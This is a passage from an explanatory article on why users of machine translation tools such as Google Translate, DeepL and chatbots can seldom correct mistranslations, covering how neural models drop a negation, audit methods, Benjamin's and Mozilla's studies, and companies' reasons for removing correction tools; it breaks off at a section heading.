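# Why translation and language tools often cannot be corrected by their users, and what designers can do

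## How a translation model produces an error, and where a correction can go

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. Some people use a dedicated service such as Google Translate, but many others encounter it inside another product, for example under a foreign-language post on a social network or in a chatbot's reply. According to Google's own figures, more than a billion people ask the company for translation help each month, for a total of around a trillion words (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*).

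Users often see the mistakes these systems make, but what they can do about them varies a lot between products. Some tools have no way to report a mistake. Others have a button, but nobody outside the company can tell what pressing it does. In others, a correction takes effect, though sometimes only for the person who made it. Much of this results from how the software produces a translation.

In a 44-language test that began in December 2014, Google Translate sometimes turned "I will be unavailable tomorrow" into a well-formed sentence meaning "I will be available tomorrow". *Qualitative Analysis of Google Translate across 108 Languages*, a chapter of the web book Teach You Backwards, describes the test. The Hebrew output differed from a human translation only by one short word for "not". The wrong Irish version still scored 64 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard automatic measure of how closely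 a machine translation's wording matches a human's, so a developer who watched only the scores would have had little reason to look at it. In German, the correct sentence is *Ich werde morgen nicht verfügbar sein*, and removing *nicht* reverses its meaning.

### Why no single entry holds the error

A dictionary, or a rule-based translation program of the kind linguists used to write by hand, contains a line that pairs *unavailable* with *nicht verfügbar*. If the line is wrong, an editor can find and change it, and the next lookup gives the new answer.

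A neural translation model has no such line. Its developers start with a very large collection of sentences with human translations, and a network of arithmetic operations whose results depend on the model's weights. These are millions or billions of numbers, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds in a source sentence, and the network computes a probability for every word that could come next in the translation. The program compares these probabilities with the word the human translator chose, then adjusts the weights very slightly to make that word more probable. After many repetitions, the weights produce good translations even of sentences that were not in the examples.

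To translate, the network does the same computation without the adjustment. It computes probabilities for the first word, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for the next word. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after *Ich werde morgen* the model gives *verfügbar* a probability of 0.5 and *nicht* 0.4. A program that always takes the most likely word writes *verfügbar* and then *sein*, which produces a fluent sentence without the negation.

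Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce text word by word from fixed numbers, but most of their training text is not translations. They learn to continue all kinds of writing, and in doing so they learn to translate, among other abilities. According to Yao, Google Translate started as a statistical system in 2006, switched to neural networks in 2016, and now uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models.

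The 2014 error therefore came from a statistical system, but neural systems make similar errors. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) found that when these systems mishandle a negation, the most significant fault is leaving it untranslated, although deeper and more advanced networks handled negation better. The training examples may be part of the cause, because translators often rephrase a negation (*unavailable* might become the equivalent of *away*), which could make it harder for a model to learn that "not" in one language calls for "not" in the other. The researchers also found that the models could tell negation words from other words very well, and when they analysed how information flowed through the network, they found no defect that would help to detect or fix the omission.

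Koehn and Knowles (2017) write in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that the reason for a particular word choice is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". Researchers can now trace somewhat more of this computation. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model then produced the answer in the language of the question. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on several mixtures of languages and saw a similar arrangement, with the language-specific work in the later layers.

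Neither group was studying corrections, but their findings suggest that the weights that contribute to a missing *nicht* probably also affect other sentences and other languages. An engineer who altered those weights by hand to fix one sentence could not easily predict what else would change. Inspection is also slow. At the time of the experiment, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what their method showed for a prompt of only tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

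When training ends, the developer fixes the model's weights and puts it into service. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company may collect feedback and train a new version on it, but this happens apart from the running service, and users get the new version only when the company releases it. Until then, everyone uses the same set of weights, the shared model, and a user's objection to a translation does not change it.

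Developers freeze a model partly because testers can vouch for it only as long as it stays the way it was when they tested it. Freezing also avoids catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose older abilities as it trains on new material. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, an experimental method by which a model updates its own weights from new input. SEAL still has this problem.

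### What a user can send back

Explicit feedback, which a user intends as a comment on the translation, can be a report or a correction. A report signals that an output is wrong without offering a replacement, while a correction supplies a replacement for all or part of it. Google Translate's web page accepts both. According to Google's *Submit Translate feedback*, a user clicks "Rate this translation", chooses "Good translation" or "Poor translation", and may then pick a reason from a short list. To report the lost negation, the user would choose "Poor translation" and then "Unintended meaning". The user can then correct it by clicking "Suggest an edit", typing *Ich werde morgen nicht verfügbar sein* and submitting it.

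Implicit feedback is whatever the user's behaviour suggests. Someone who sees the wrong German and immediately retypes the request as "I will not be available tomorrow" may have noticed the error, or may only have changed their mind about the wording. Someone who copies the wrong sentence into an email looks like a satisfied customer in the usage log. If a German-speaking colleague then adds the missing *nicht* before the email goes out, the maker of the translation tool can't see the correction because it happens in a mail program.

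A feedback channel starts with a button for submitting a report or correction, but it also includes a decision on that submission and, if the decision warrants it, a change in the product.

### Four scopes

A correction can take effect in four places, and the choice settles who gets any good from it.

| Scope | What happens to the lost "not" | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| This output | The user types in *nicht*, or picks a better version from several | The sender and the recipient of this one message |
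| This session | The user points out the omission, and the chatbot translates again with that remark in its input | The same user, until the conversation ends |
| Account or organisation | A stored note or list of terms accompanies later requests | The account holder, or everyone in the organisation |
| Shared model | The maker trains a new version on this correction and many others | Every user, including people who would never have spotted the error |

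*Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) presents Google Translate's alternative translations as a help with idioms and tone. These alternatives belong in the top row. They let a user get a better translation, but choosing one does not in itself change what the next person receives.

Chatbots appear to take correction well. If a user tells one that it dropped a negation, it will usually apologise and supply the right sentence, but the model's weights do not change. At every turn the software feeds the conversation so far back into the model, so the complaint becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next words. This is called in-context learning, and MIT EECS explains that what the model picks up this way disappears before the next conversation.

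Memory features extend the effect from the session to the account. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information that the program draws from past chats. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also used a background process that assembles such information from many conversations. None of this trains the model either. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the arrangement to a man who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes, with the notes kept in a separate database that the program consults when needed. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so the session and the account have to be cleared separately.

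An older equivalent for organisations is the glossary, a list of source terms with the translations that the system must use. A hospital could agree once on a translation for "unavailable" and spare all its staff the error.

Notes and glossaries are much easier to correct than weights because somebody can find the faulty entry and delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative draws the same contrast for harmful material, between removing a document, which is easy, and removing a learned pattern from a model's parameters, which nobody can yet do reliably. But a correction in a note or glossary may reach only one user. A bilingual user might correct their own account until it always gets a sentence right, and not know that strangers are still sending the wrong translation. Only a change by the tool's maker helps those strangers, and a mistaken or malicious correction made for everyone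 would reach them too.

### Who notices, and what they know

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) points out that these lay users may know little or nothing of at least one of the two languages.

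A reader who knows only one of the two languages is unlikely to notice the lost "not". The English-speaking sender cannot read the German, and the German recipient sees a well-formed sentence. Errors by older systems were easier to spot. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural system with a phrase-based statistical system of similar overall quality. Given a German phrase meaning that police closed in on a man, the statistical system left the unfamiliar verb in German, so any reader could see that something had gone wrong, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed" him. The neural system also dropped more words, an estimated 3,769 of the 64,379 examined, compared with 2,274 for the statistical system.

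People in this position do find ways to check. *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Robertson, Deng and colleagues) analysed an August 2020 survey of 119 regular users, most of them in research or technology jobs and proficient in English. Some compared several tools, or translated the output back into the original language. Back-translation would probably expose the missing negation, but Carpuat and colleagues describe a study in which it made senders more confident without improving the text. This reader can usefully report that something seems off and provide context. For example, the recipient may know that the sender is on leave, and the sender can say what the message was for. Carpuat and colleagues add that even people who know only one language can sometimes revise a machine translation if they have background knowledge or a choice of translations.

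A bilingual user who looks at both texts can quickly see the error and type the correct sentence, which makes bilingual users the natural source of corrections for a consumer tool. But a bilingual user who is not a translator may be unsure of the right term in a medical letter, or may "correct" a regional usage that is fine where the reader lives.

By the estimate above, about three in ten thousand users are professional translators. They are trained, usually specialise in a subject, and habitually ask for a brief, meaning the purpose of the text and its intended readers. They can supply a full post-edit (the machine's translation as corrected by a person) and can say whether the fault lies in one sentence or in a term that will recur.

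The person a text describes may not be a user of the tool. If a tool mistranslates "Dr Weber will be unavailable tomorrow", Dr Weber may be the one who finds patients waiting at a locked door. In a much more serious case, a Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic caption "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". Police arrested him and, as Teach You Backwards recounts, questioned him for several hours. He was both the author and the subject of the caption and could have explained it at once, but the translation was on someone else's screen. Third parties tend to learn of an error from its consequences. They can supply the facts and describe the harm, but they often cannot quote the faulty output or say which tool produced it.

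### Three cases

Sometimes a person who notices an error has no channel for reporting it. For example, when a web shop publishes machine-translated pages without saying so, the reader may not even know that a machine made the error.

In a channel without visible effect, users can submit reports or corrections but never learn what became of them. Google invites users to improve Translate, but its instructions end at the word "Submit" and include nothing about who reads a suggestion or when a translation might change. This doesn't show that Google discards the suggestions. Users would also hear nothing if staff rejected an edit for good reasons, or if it went into a training set with millions of others and had no effect that its author could recognise.

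A working correction channel leads to a decision that somebody can check, and to a change when one is warranted. It need not grant every request, since some corrections are wrong, but it must work at a stated scope. A chatbot that restores a missing "not" when asked has a working channel for that conversation, but its maker may offer no visible channel, or none at all, for correcting the model that everyone else uses.

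## How to check whether a tool can be corrected

A user who presses "Submit" and gets a thank-you message cannot tell whether the correction will ever have an effect. An outsider can find out more by submitting a correction, waiting, and checking whether the output changes. But the output may also change because the company releases a new model, other users submit the same correction, or the software gives different answers on different days. A careful audit consists mostly of ruling out these other explanations.

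### An audit in six steps

1. Find the control. Look on the screen where the translation appears, on the website and in the phone app, both signed in and signed out. A help page isn't enough, because companies move and remove buttons. Note whether the control accepts a report, a correction or both, and what the company promises to do with it. This rules out the possibility that a channel exists and you missed it. If you find nothing, the audit ends here.

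2. Submit a known correction. Pick a phrase that the tool gets wrong, have two fluent speakers agree on the right version, and submit exactly that. An ordinary but unpopular phrase is best, because strangers are unlikely to be correcting it too. If two translations are equally good, submit the one the tool is less likely to reach by itself, so that a later match is harder to put down to coincidence. Submit only true corrections, since other people may end up receiving them.

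3. Record the output before and just after you submit. Keep the exact source text, the date, the device and, if the tool shows it, the model version. Punctuation and capital letters matter, because they can change what Google Translate returns. Several runs on the same day reveal how much the output varies anyway. A run from a second account reveals whether a change reached anyone else or only the person who asked for it.

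4. Retest at intervals, for example after a day, a week, a month and three months. This catches slow changes, and also fixes that disappear with the next release. A dated record can be compared with the company's announcements of new models.

5. Test variants. Change the subject from "I" to "she", or put the phrase inside a longer sentence. If only the exact phrase improves, the company has probably stored an answer for that phrase, and the model still makes the error everywhere else.

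6. Compare with phrases nobody corrected. Prepare corrections for, say, 40 mistranslated phrases, choose 20 of them by lot, and submit only those. Suppose that a year later 8 of the 20 submitted corrections match the tool's output. If 7 of the 20 that you held back match too, the tool was improving anyway and the submissions probably made little difference.

The last step takes the most work, and an audit without it is hard to interpret.

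### Benjamin's four-year test of Google Translate

The lost "not" in "I will be unavailable tomorrow" comes from an audit of this kind. Martin Benjamin, who wrote Teach You Backwards, is not a neutral observer of Google, since he directs Kamusi, a dictionary project that builds its own translation tools. He wanted to know whether Google Translate learned from its "suggest an edit" feature. In December 2014 he asked speakers of 44 languages to judge its translation of the sentence and submit a better one where necessary.

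More than 200 people answered Benjamin's survey that month. In 33 languages, every respondent called the translation marginal or wrong. In seven, including Danish, Finnish and Ukrainian, every respondent rated it very good or perfect, and as far as he knows nobody submitted an edit. Participants submitted at least one edit for each of the other 37. He chose the phrase partly because strangers were unlikely to be correcting it, whereas many might correct "Happy birthday".

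In December 2018 he ran the sentence again and compared the results with the edits.

| Result in December 2018 | Languages |
|---|---|
| Identical to the only edit submitted | 9 |
| Identical to one of several edits submitted | 5 |
| Changed, but to something no participant had submitted | 21 |
| Unchanged despite two edits (Russian) | 1 |
| Now correct, but the participant had not told Benjamin what the edit was (Malayalam) | 1 |

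Of the 37 languages, 14 (38%) matched a submission and 22 did not. Agreement among contributors did not guarantee a match. Five Germans independently submitted *Ich werde morgen nicht verfügbar sein*, but four years later Google Translate gave a different sentence, which an evaluator judged worse than the 2014 version.

In eight of the 22 languages without a match, the translation still went from unacceptable to understandable, though often with a flaw. The Hungarian, for example, joined a singular subject to a plural verb. The Russian sentence stayed the same. Two thirds of the men had rated it highly, but for a woman it was ungrammatical and hinted at sexual availability.

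Benjamin concludes that the edits led to an improvement in at most two fifths of the languages, and that Google ignored most submissions. Two fifths is a fair upper limit for this phrase. But his evidence doesn't show that Google ignored most submissions, since it could have trained on an edit without ever reproducing it word for word.

The true effect could also be much smaller than 38%, perhaps zero. Translations also changed in five of the seven languages for which nobody submitted an edit, so Google Translate was changing without the participants' help. Those seven languages can't serve as a control group, because their translations were already good and Benjamin had no held-back corrections to compare with the new output. Google also switched from statistical to neural translation halfway through the test, and a better system will sometimes produce the standard translation without user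 edits.

Benjamin also acknowledges that someone at Google could have fixed the sentence by hand, because he recruited through LinkedIn translation groups that he writes certainly included Google staff. The test used only one sentence and one retest, so the results can't show when a translation changed or whether neighbouring translations changed with it. It is therefore poor evidence that any correction worked, though it is good evidence that a correction could go four years without visible effect, even when several people agreed on it.

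### A stronger design, from YouTube

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an audit that did have a control group. It tested whether pressing a button changed YouTube's video recommendations, and the same question applies to language tools. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* summarises the results, and its *Quantitative study* explains the method.

In a Mozilla study, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned a function to each volunteer's button. For some it sent YouTube a "dislike", for others "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", and for others it removed the video from their watch history. One group had a placebo button that did nothing. Another group saw no extra button, so Mozilla could compare how often people used the controls with and without it.

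Mozilla collected data from 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022. After it removed bots and other odd cases, 22,722 participants remained, of whom 6,147 had rejected a total of 30,314 videos. Mozilla then paired rejected videos with later recommendations and counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to the rejected video. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 of the roughly 163 million pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated similarity for the rest.

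Tubefilter (2022) reported the rate of bad recommendations in each group, and Mozilla worked out what share of them each control had prevented.

| What the button did | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Removed the video from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

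These rates come from high-risk pairs that the research assistants assessed, so they don't mean that 39% of everything YouTube recommended was unwanted. The important result is the difference between the groups. Without the placebo group, someone who pressed "Not interested" and found about two thirds of these pairs acceptable might have credited the button, even though a dummy button did nearly as well.

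Mozilla's volunteers also showed why it is worth retesting. One of them removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Similar videos, about people who drank lava lamps or ate silica gel, were still appearing a week later, and again after one, two and three months.

In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, a YouTube spokesperson objected that Mozilla had not taken account of how the systems work, and said the controls do not filter out whole topics because this could create echo chambers. Mozilla had conceded that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic for good, and that what people watched afterwards might justify some of the recommendations. The two sides partly disagree about how much the controls should cover. If YouTube promises only that a button will remove one video, the button has not failed when similar videos appear, even if the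 user hoped to avoid them. An auditor of a translation tool faces the same problem with variants of a phrase, and should write down what the company promises before testing for more.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found that "Not interested", the weakest control in Mozilla's study, was the most effective one they tested. In August 2022 they ran 139 simulated users, each with its own Google account. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheist criticism of religion, and then repeated a single action 40 times. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Among simulated users that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by 32%.

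Both results may well be right. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose to and went on using YouTube, and some may have watched more of what they had rejected or used YouTube's own buttons as well. The simulated users only pressed the button, repeatedly, on one clearly defined topic. The 88% therefore looks like what the button could achieve under ideal conditions, and Mozilla's 11% is probably closer to what an ordinary person got. Even under those conditions, none of the actions significantly reduced the topic's share of the recommendations beside a playing video. "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly everything from the channels it was used on, but similar videos from other channels remained.

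The same researchers surveyed American adults who use YouTube and found that 44% did not know "Not interested" existed. Even a working button could not help them, which is another reason to record how hard the control was to find.

These studies describe YouTube in 2021 and 2022, and its controls may behave differently now, but the design is still useful with one change. Mozilla could give different people different buttons because YouTube tailors recommendations to each account. In a translation model that everyone shares, a correction accepted from one person would also reach the placebo group, so the procedure above draws lots among phrases. Drawing lots among people makes sense only for features that affect a single account.

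### Google Translate's correction tools, 2007 to 2026

An audit also goes out of date when the company replaces the correction control, as Google has done several times. In March 2007 it announced a suggestion box for translated web pages. Moving the mouse over a sentence showed the original text and a link to "suggest a better translation" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Translate Asks You to "Suggest a Better Translation"*, 2007). Softpedia's *Google Confirms We Really Need Translators* quotes the product manager, Jeff Chin, who promised to use suggestions to improve quality "in future updates to our service".

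By 2012, more than a million websites had added Google's Website Translator, a plugin that offers visitors a machine translation of the page. Google (2012) introduced an experimental feature that let owners correct the translation of their own site. Visitors then saw the corrected version, and an owner could check the effect by loading the page. Corrections applied only to that site, and Google did not need to retrain anything to make them work.

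In April 2014, Google added an "Improve this translation" button to Google Translate. Users could already click on single words and phrases, and now they could rewrite the whole result. According to The Next Web's *Google Translate now makes it easier for you to edit* (2014), Google told them in a message that their contribution would help to improve quality and that it might show the contribution to other users anonymously. That July, Kelman (2014), a program manager at Google Translate, presented the button along with Translate Community, a site where volunteers translated short phrases and checked each other's work. She wrote that Google planned to "incorporate your corrections and over time learn your language a little better". In the Community's FAQ, Google committed more definitely to using corrections to avoid repeating the same mistakes.

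By the end of 2015, Google's *Translate Community* (2015) counted more than a million people and 50 million contributions over the past year, and credited them with the launch of ten languages. It also said the Community now supplied the translations for almost 50% of the most common phrases typed into Google Translate. This is hard to reconcile with Benjamin's claim that Google ignored most submissions, unless corrections to common and uncommon phrases fared differently, which is possible. Benjamin picked "I will be unavailable tomorrow" largely because few people ever type such a sentence. An auditor who wants to know what a company does with corrections should probably also test a few very common phrases, and accept that other people will be correcting them too.

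Benjamin also looked at what the volunteers approved. As far as he could work out, one person proposed a translation, others marked it right or wrong until it had five approvals, and Google Translate then showed it with a "verified" badge. Some verified translations were plainly wrong. The German for "chicken tenders", the strips of fried chicken, was a word for a person who looks after chickens, and the German for "delivery room", where a woman gives birth, was a word for a mailroom.

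Volunteers could make these mistakes in good faith. The site showed them a few words without context, such as "is out" or "score boosters", and asked for a yes or no. Someone who has never seen chicken tenders on a menu may find the poultry keeper translation reasonable. When Benjamin showed the mailroom translation to a group of Germans with advanced English, they saw nothing wrong with it until he explained that the context was a birth. Other translations are right in one context and wrong in another, so a man and a woman may honestly disagree about one that fits only a male speaker. The badge meant only that several people had agreed, which is much less than its name suggests. For the same reason, an audit should count improvements separately from changes, and a fluent speaker should judge the new output in context without knowing which version is the corrected one.

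In March 2024 Google closed the volunteer programme, by then called Contribute, saying that its systems had improved. Google (2024) told users in the closure notice that they could still give feedback in the Android and iPhone apps and on desktop computers. Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* reported that Google had shelved its "human feedback tool", which could be misread as the end of all user feedback, but the article also mentioned the remaining ratings.

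In 2026, the desktop panel still let users rate translations and suggest edits. Google lists six reasons for a poor translation: unintended meaning, awkward or incoherent, too formal or casual, wrong gender, inappropriate or offensive, and other. Users could therefore still submit individual corrections, but the organised volunteering had ended, and volunteers no longer checked each other's work. Google has also added features that help readers but don't collect corrections. Dataconomy describes an "Understand" button, which explains a phrase, and an "Ask" button for follow-up questions.

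Nobody appears to have repeated Benjamin's test on the present panel, so the panel's effect on the shared model is unknown. Some Google search results carry a related option to suggest a translation, and Google openly tells people who use it that they will not get a direct reply.

### How other tools compare

Most products offer more than one control, and the controls often belong to different cases. In DeepL, a German translation service, for example, clicking on a word in a translation brings up alternatives, and choosing one can rearrange the rest of the sentence. DeepL offers this in 30 languages, though not for translated files. Users can also save a preferred alternative to their default glossary, and DeepL promises that the software will then always use it. Users can easily check both effects. DeepL's help centre index, *Features*, still listed alternatives and glossaries in July 2026,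 along with the editing of translated files.

A correction's effect on other DeepL users is harder to see. DeepL said in a 2024 version of its privacy policy that it used texts and corrections for a limited time to train its networks. It checked corrections for accuracy on its servers, but the policy does not mention telling users the result. Under that policy, glossary entries stayed in the user's browser, so a user who switched computers would have lost them.

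The first step of an audit is to look at the screen, because a tool's help page may describe a correction link that users cannot find. Microsoft's *Translator for Bing help and FAQs* tells users to click "Suggest an edit", type a correction and submit it. But in *Microsoft Translate*, a question on Microsoft's forum, minawassef78 (2024) asked how to report an error because the site seemed to have no feedback link. The question has no replies. The link may have been missing that month, or only on some devices, or the user may have overlooked it.

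In Apple's Safari browser, a reader of a translated page can choose "Report Translation Issue" to send the translation to Apple for review, according to Apple's *Translate a webpage in Safari on Mac*. The reader has no field for entering a better translation. Apple Intelligence, the set of language and image features built into Apple's devices, has a fuller form called "Report a Concern", with categories and room for comments. Apple may use these reports to train models, and it records which version of the model produced the output. Engineers and auditors need the model version to reproduce an error, but few tools display it.

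VoiceTra is a speech translation app from NICT, a Japanese research institute. Its users can mark whether an error occurred in the recognition of their speech, the translation, the translation back into their own language, or the synthetic voice. In *Report Errors*, NICT asks for these reports to improve the app. Someone who knows only one of the two languages can still usefully report that the app misheard them. On Roblox, a social gaming platform that translates games automatically, players can select text and report its translation as inaccurate.

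The table sorts these tools into the three cases based on their makers' descriptions, and also includes the two chatbots from the previous section. A proper audit might show that some channels marked "no visible effect" do work.

| Tool | For the user's own translations | For everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Works for this output (alternatives) | No visible effect (ratings and suggested edits) |
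| DeepL | Works for this output (alternatives) and later ones (glossary) | No visible effect (corrections may enter training) |
| Microsoft's Bing Translator | No lasting correction described | No visible effect if the edit link appears, otherwise no channel |
| Safari | No channel | No visible effect (reports only) |
| Apple Intelligence | No channel through the report form | No visible effect (reports with comments) |
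| ChatGPT and Claude | Works for the session, and for the account with ChatGPT's memory | No channel through the conversation itself |
| VoiceTra | No channel through the report form | No visible effect (reports by stage) |
| Roblox | No channel for players through the report form | No visible effect (reports on selected text) |

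## Why makers leave out or remove correction tools

Companies seldom explain why a product has no correction button, but they sometimes explain why they removed one. Google said its systems had improved when it closed its volunteer programme. Microsoft cited privacy law when it stopped accepting edits from readers, and it pointed business customers to a different tool. Other suggested reasons, such as the cost of checking submissions or the fear of keeping a record of errors, are inferred from how companies behave.

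Makers may not state all their reasons for leaving out correction tools, and outsiders may infer some of them correctly. One way to test a stated or inferred reason is to look for a case where it does not apply. For example, if a company leaves out corrections to protect confidential text, that reason does not apply to a product whose texts it already keeps for training.

### Better models, and the dispute over Contribute

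When Google announced the closure of Contribute in March 2024, it recalled that volunteers had often helped "when Translate missed the mark", but decided that its systems had improved enough to work without them. In a second statement, quoted by Slator, Google credited the volunteers with helping it add languages.

There is a good case for leaving out or removing correction tools. As a system gets better, fewer of the edits people send in are improvements, and a volunteer who sees three words without context may replace a good translation with a worse one. Translation has also improved a lot for languages that once needed volunteers' help. Google's *India's second Translatathon needs you!* (December 2015) asked volunteers to work on Bengali, Telugu and Tamil, which had too little text on the internet. In April 2026, Yao listed English to Bengali among the most common language pairs on Google's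 translation service. Heavy use doesn't prove that the translations are good, but people would probably not keep using them if they were useless.

Adam Bittlingmayer, a former Google Translate engineer who runs the translation technology company ModelFront, gave Slator a less flattering account. He said that search, advertising, video and social feeds had learned from human feedback on a large scale since the 2000s, but "in translation, we've failed to use human feedback despite leading on model architecture". He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his account is compatible with Google's. The models may have improved largely without the volunteers, and Google may have closed a tool it had never learned to use well. If so, past progress did not depend on the feedback, but it is still unclear how much better the translations could have been with it.

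A volunteer for Fulfulde, a West African language with about 37 million speakers, asked whether all the contributors' work had gone to waste. The language had received 52,600 contributions by 23 March 2024, which the volunteer took as proof that many people wanted to promote and revive it. Google has not said how many of the contributions it used. The objection is still serious, because better models help least with languages that have little text to learn from.

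About three months after the closure, Google Translate added 110 languages to its existing 133 (Nauendorff, 2024, *Google Translate's Latest Update Is Reshaping The World*). ITPulse reports that Afar had received the most volunteer contributions of any language in the launch, and TechBuild.Africa lists Fulani, also called Fulfulde, among the languages Google Translate now covers. So the volunteers' work was probably not all wasted. But Google added the new languages just after it had shut the programme in which their speakers could have checked each other's corrections, and a newly added language is likely to need more correcting than an old one.

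Better models also leave errors that are harder to see. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI, examined 119 articles in ten language pairs. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that its translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three quarters of the corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. An encyclopedia has stricter standards than a tourist reading a menu, so most users would want far fewer changes. But Colliander also cites Carol Bereuter, a medical translator who saw an AI turn the Greek letter for "micro" into "milli" in a text that read quite naturally. That error makes a dose a thousand times too high. If users stop noticing errors, they send fewer edits, and a company that counts edits could mistake the drop for better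 quality.

Google closed Contribute for every language at once. Translation quality had improved, and that probably played a part, but it doesn't explain why the languages with the weakest translations lost their volunteers along with the strongest. If quality had been the only reason, Google would probably have closed the programme one language at a time, starting with those that had the best translations, and published the measurements behind each decision.

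### Confidential text

To check a correction, somebody usually has to read the text it belongs to. A doctor who corrects a mistranslated letter may send a patient's diagnosis to the translation company, and the person who reads it there may not be an employee. When Microsoft began asking users in January 2021 whether it could use their voice recordings, it said that staff and contractors might listen to and transcribe the clips (Slator's *Microsoft Language Data Policy Change for Translation and Machine Translation*).

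Microsoft also provides the clearest documented case of a correction tool being removed for privacy reasons. Its Collaborative Translation Framework let readers of machine-translated websites suggest better translations and vote on each other's suggestions. On 31 January 2018, Microsoft disabled the functions that other companies' software used to submit these edits. *Microsoft MT*, an entry in the issue tracker of the Okapi Framework, a set of translation tools that used these functions, relays the explanation that the change was part of complying with an EU privacy regulation.

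That same month Microsoft stopped keeping the text that businesses and developers sent to its translation service. It had previously kept a random, anonymised sample of 10% for training, and only subscribers to at least 250 million characters a month could ask to be left out. Microsoft (2018) admitted that, as a result, its support staff could no longer investigate a particular translation problem, because they could see how many characters a customer had used but not the text itself.

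A company can stop keeping everyone's text and still accept a sentence that a user deliberately sends. It could show users exactly what it will store and let them remove names first. This works well for someone who wrote the text, but less well for a doctor submitting text about a patient, because the doctor cannot consent on the patient's behalf and may not recognise every detail that could identify the patient.

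Companies handle this problem differently for free and paying customers in their product terms. In its terms for free services, DeepL (2024) reserves the right to train on users' texts and corrections, and forbids users to enter confidential or personal data. It defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. Read literally, this rules out "Dr Weber will be unavailable tomorrow" and much else that people want to translate.

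Customers who pay for DeepL Pro may enter such text under certain legal conditions. According to DeepL's *Privacy Policy*, the company deletes their texts after translating them and does not use them to improve the service. Customers can choose to store some material for their own use, including a translation memory, a collection of approved sentence pairs that the software reuses when similar text appears. The September 2026 version, as quoted by TooLongDidntRead's *Privacy Policy* (2026), adds a feature that adapts translations to a customer's stored sentences and reference documents. DeepL promises to use this material only within that customer's account and never for training.

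| Service | What the company keeps | Whether it may train on it | Lasting corrections for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL, free | Texts and corrections, for a limited time | Yes | Glossary |
| DeepL Pro | Only what the customer chooses to store | No | Glossary, translation memory, reference documents |
| Microsoft's free translation apps, in 2018 | Possibly a small portion of texts | Yes | None described |
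| Azure Translator, Microsoft's business service | No record of submitted text | No | Custom models |

DeepL's free users may therefore influence the shared model without ever seeing an effect. Paying customers see their corrections take effect, but those corrections don't change the shared model. Professional translators and hospitals probably make the most careful corrections, but they have good reason to pay, and when they do, nobody else benefits from their work.

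Confidentiality is a believable reason for removing a correction tool when the company also stops using the text itself, as Microsoft did for its business service. In 2026 Microsoft still tells customers that it has no record of what they submit. Confidentiality is a poor explanation for the lack of a correction button in a free app whose maker already keeps some of the text for training.

### Buyers who are not the users

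Microsoft (2017) gave its customers a second account of the Collaborative Translation Framework's closure, describing it as a move to a better tool, the Translator Hub. With the Hub, a business could upload original sentences with revised translations in batches, retrain its own version of the system, and show the results to its customers. It could also decide whether Microsoft might use these edits to improve translation for everyone.

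The readers who used to suggest edits had no part in this arrangement, but leaving them out can be defended. A shop or a hospital is responsible for what its website says, knows which terms it prefers, and may not want strangers to rewrite its pages. Paying customers also fund the service, so it makes sense to build what they ask for.

The buyer of a translation tool is often the last to learn of an error. A British shop owner who pays for a Finnish version of a website usually can't read Finnish, while the Finnish customer who can read it has no account with Microsoft. When Microsoft introduced the feedback feature in an earlier version of its translation service, it said readers could propose changes and the site owner could approve them in bulk from a dashboard. Microsoft's *Collaborative Translation Framework (CTF)* recommended reader feedback as a very powerful tool, even when the reader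 was not an expert in the original language. Microsoft's guide for developers moving to the next version lists the functions for submitting edits as no longer supported and doesn't name a replacement.

Buyers can also get information about a product that doesn't help them judge its output. DeepL may tell an employer how many characters and documents its staff have translated, and when they last used the service. The employer can use this information to decide how many subscriptions to pay for, but not to find out how often staff had to correct the translations.

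Comparing the administrator's settings with the page an ordinary reader sees can show whether the maker has this motive. If the administrator can edit glossaries and train custom models, but the reader can't report a wrong word, then the maker has built correction for the buyer. This explanation would be less convincing if the maker also offered readers a report form and most buyers switched it off, because then the buyers would have made the decision.

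### The cost of checking

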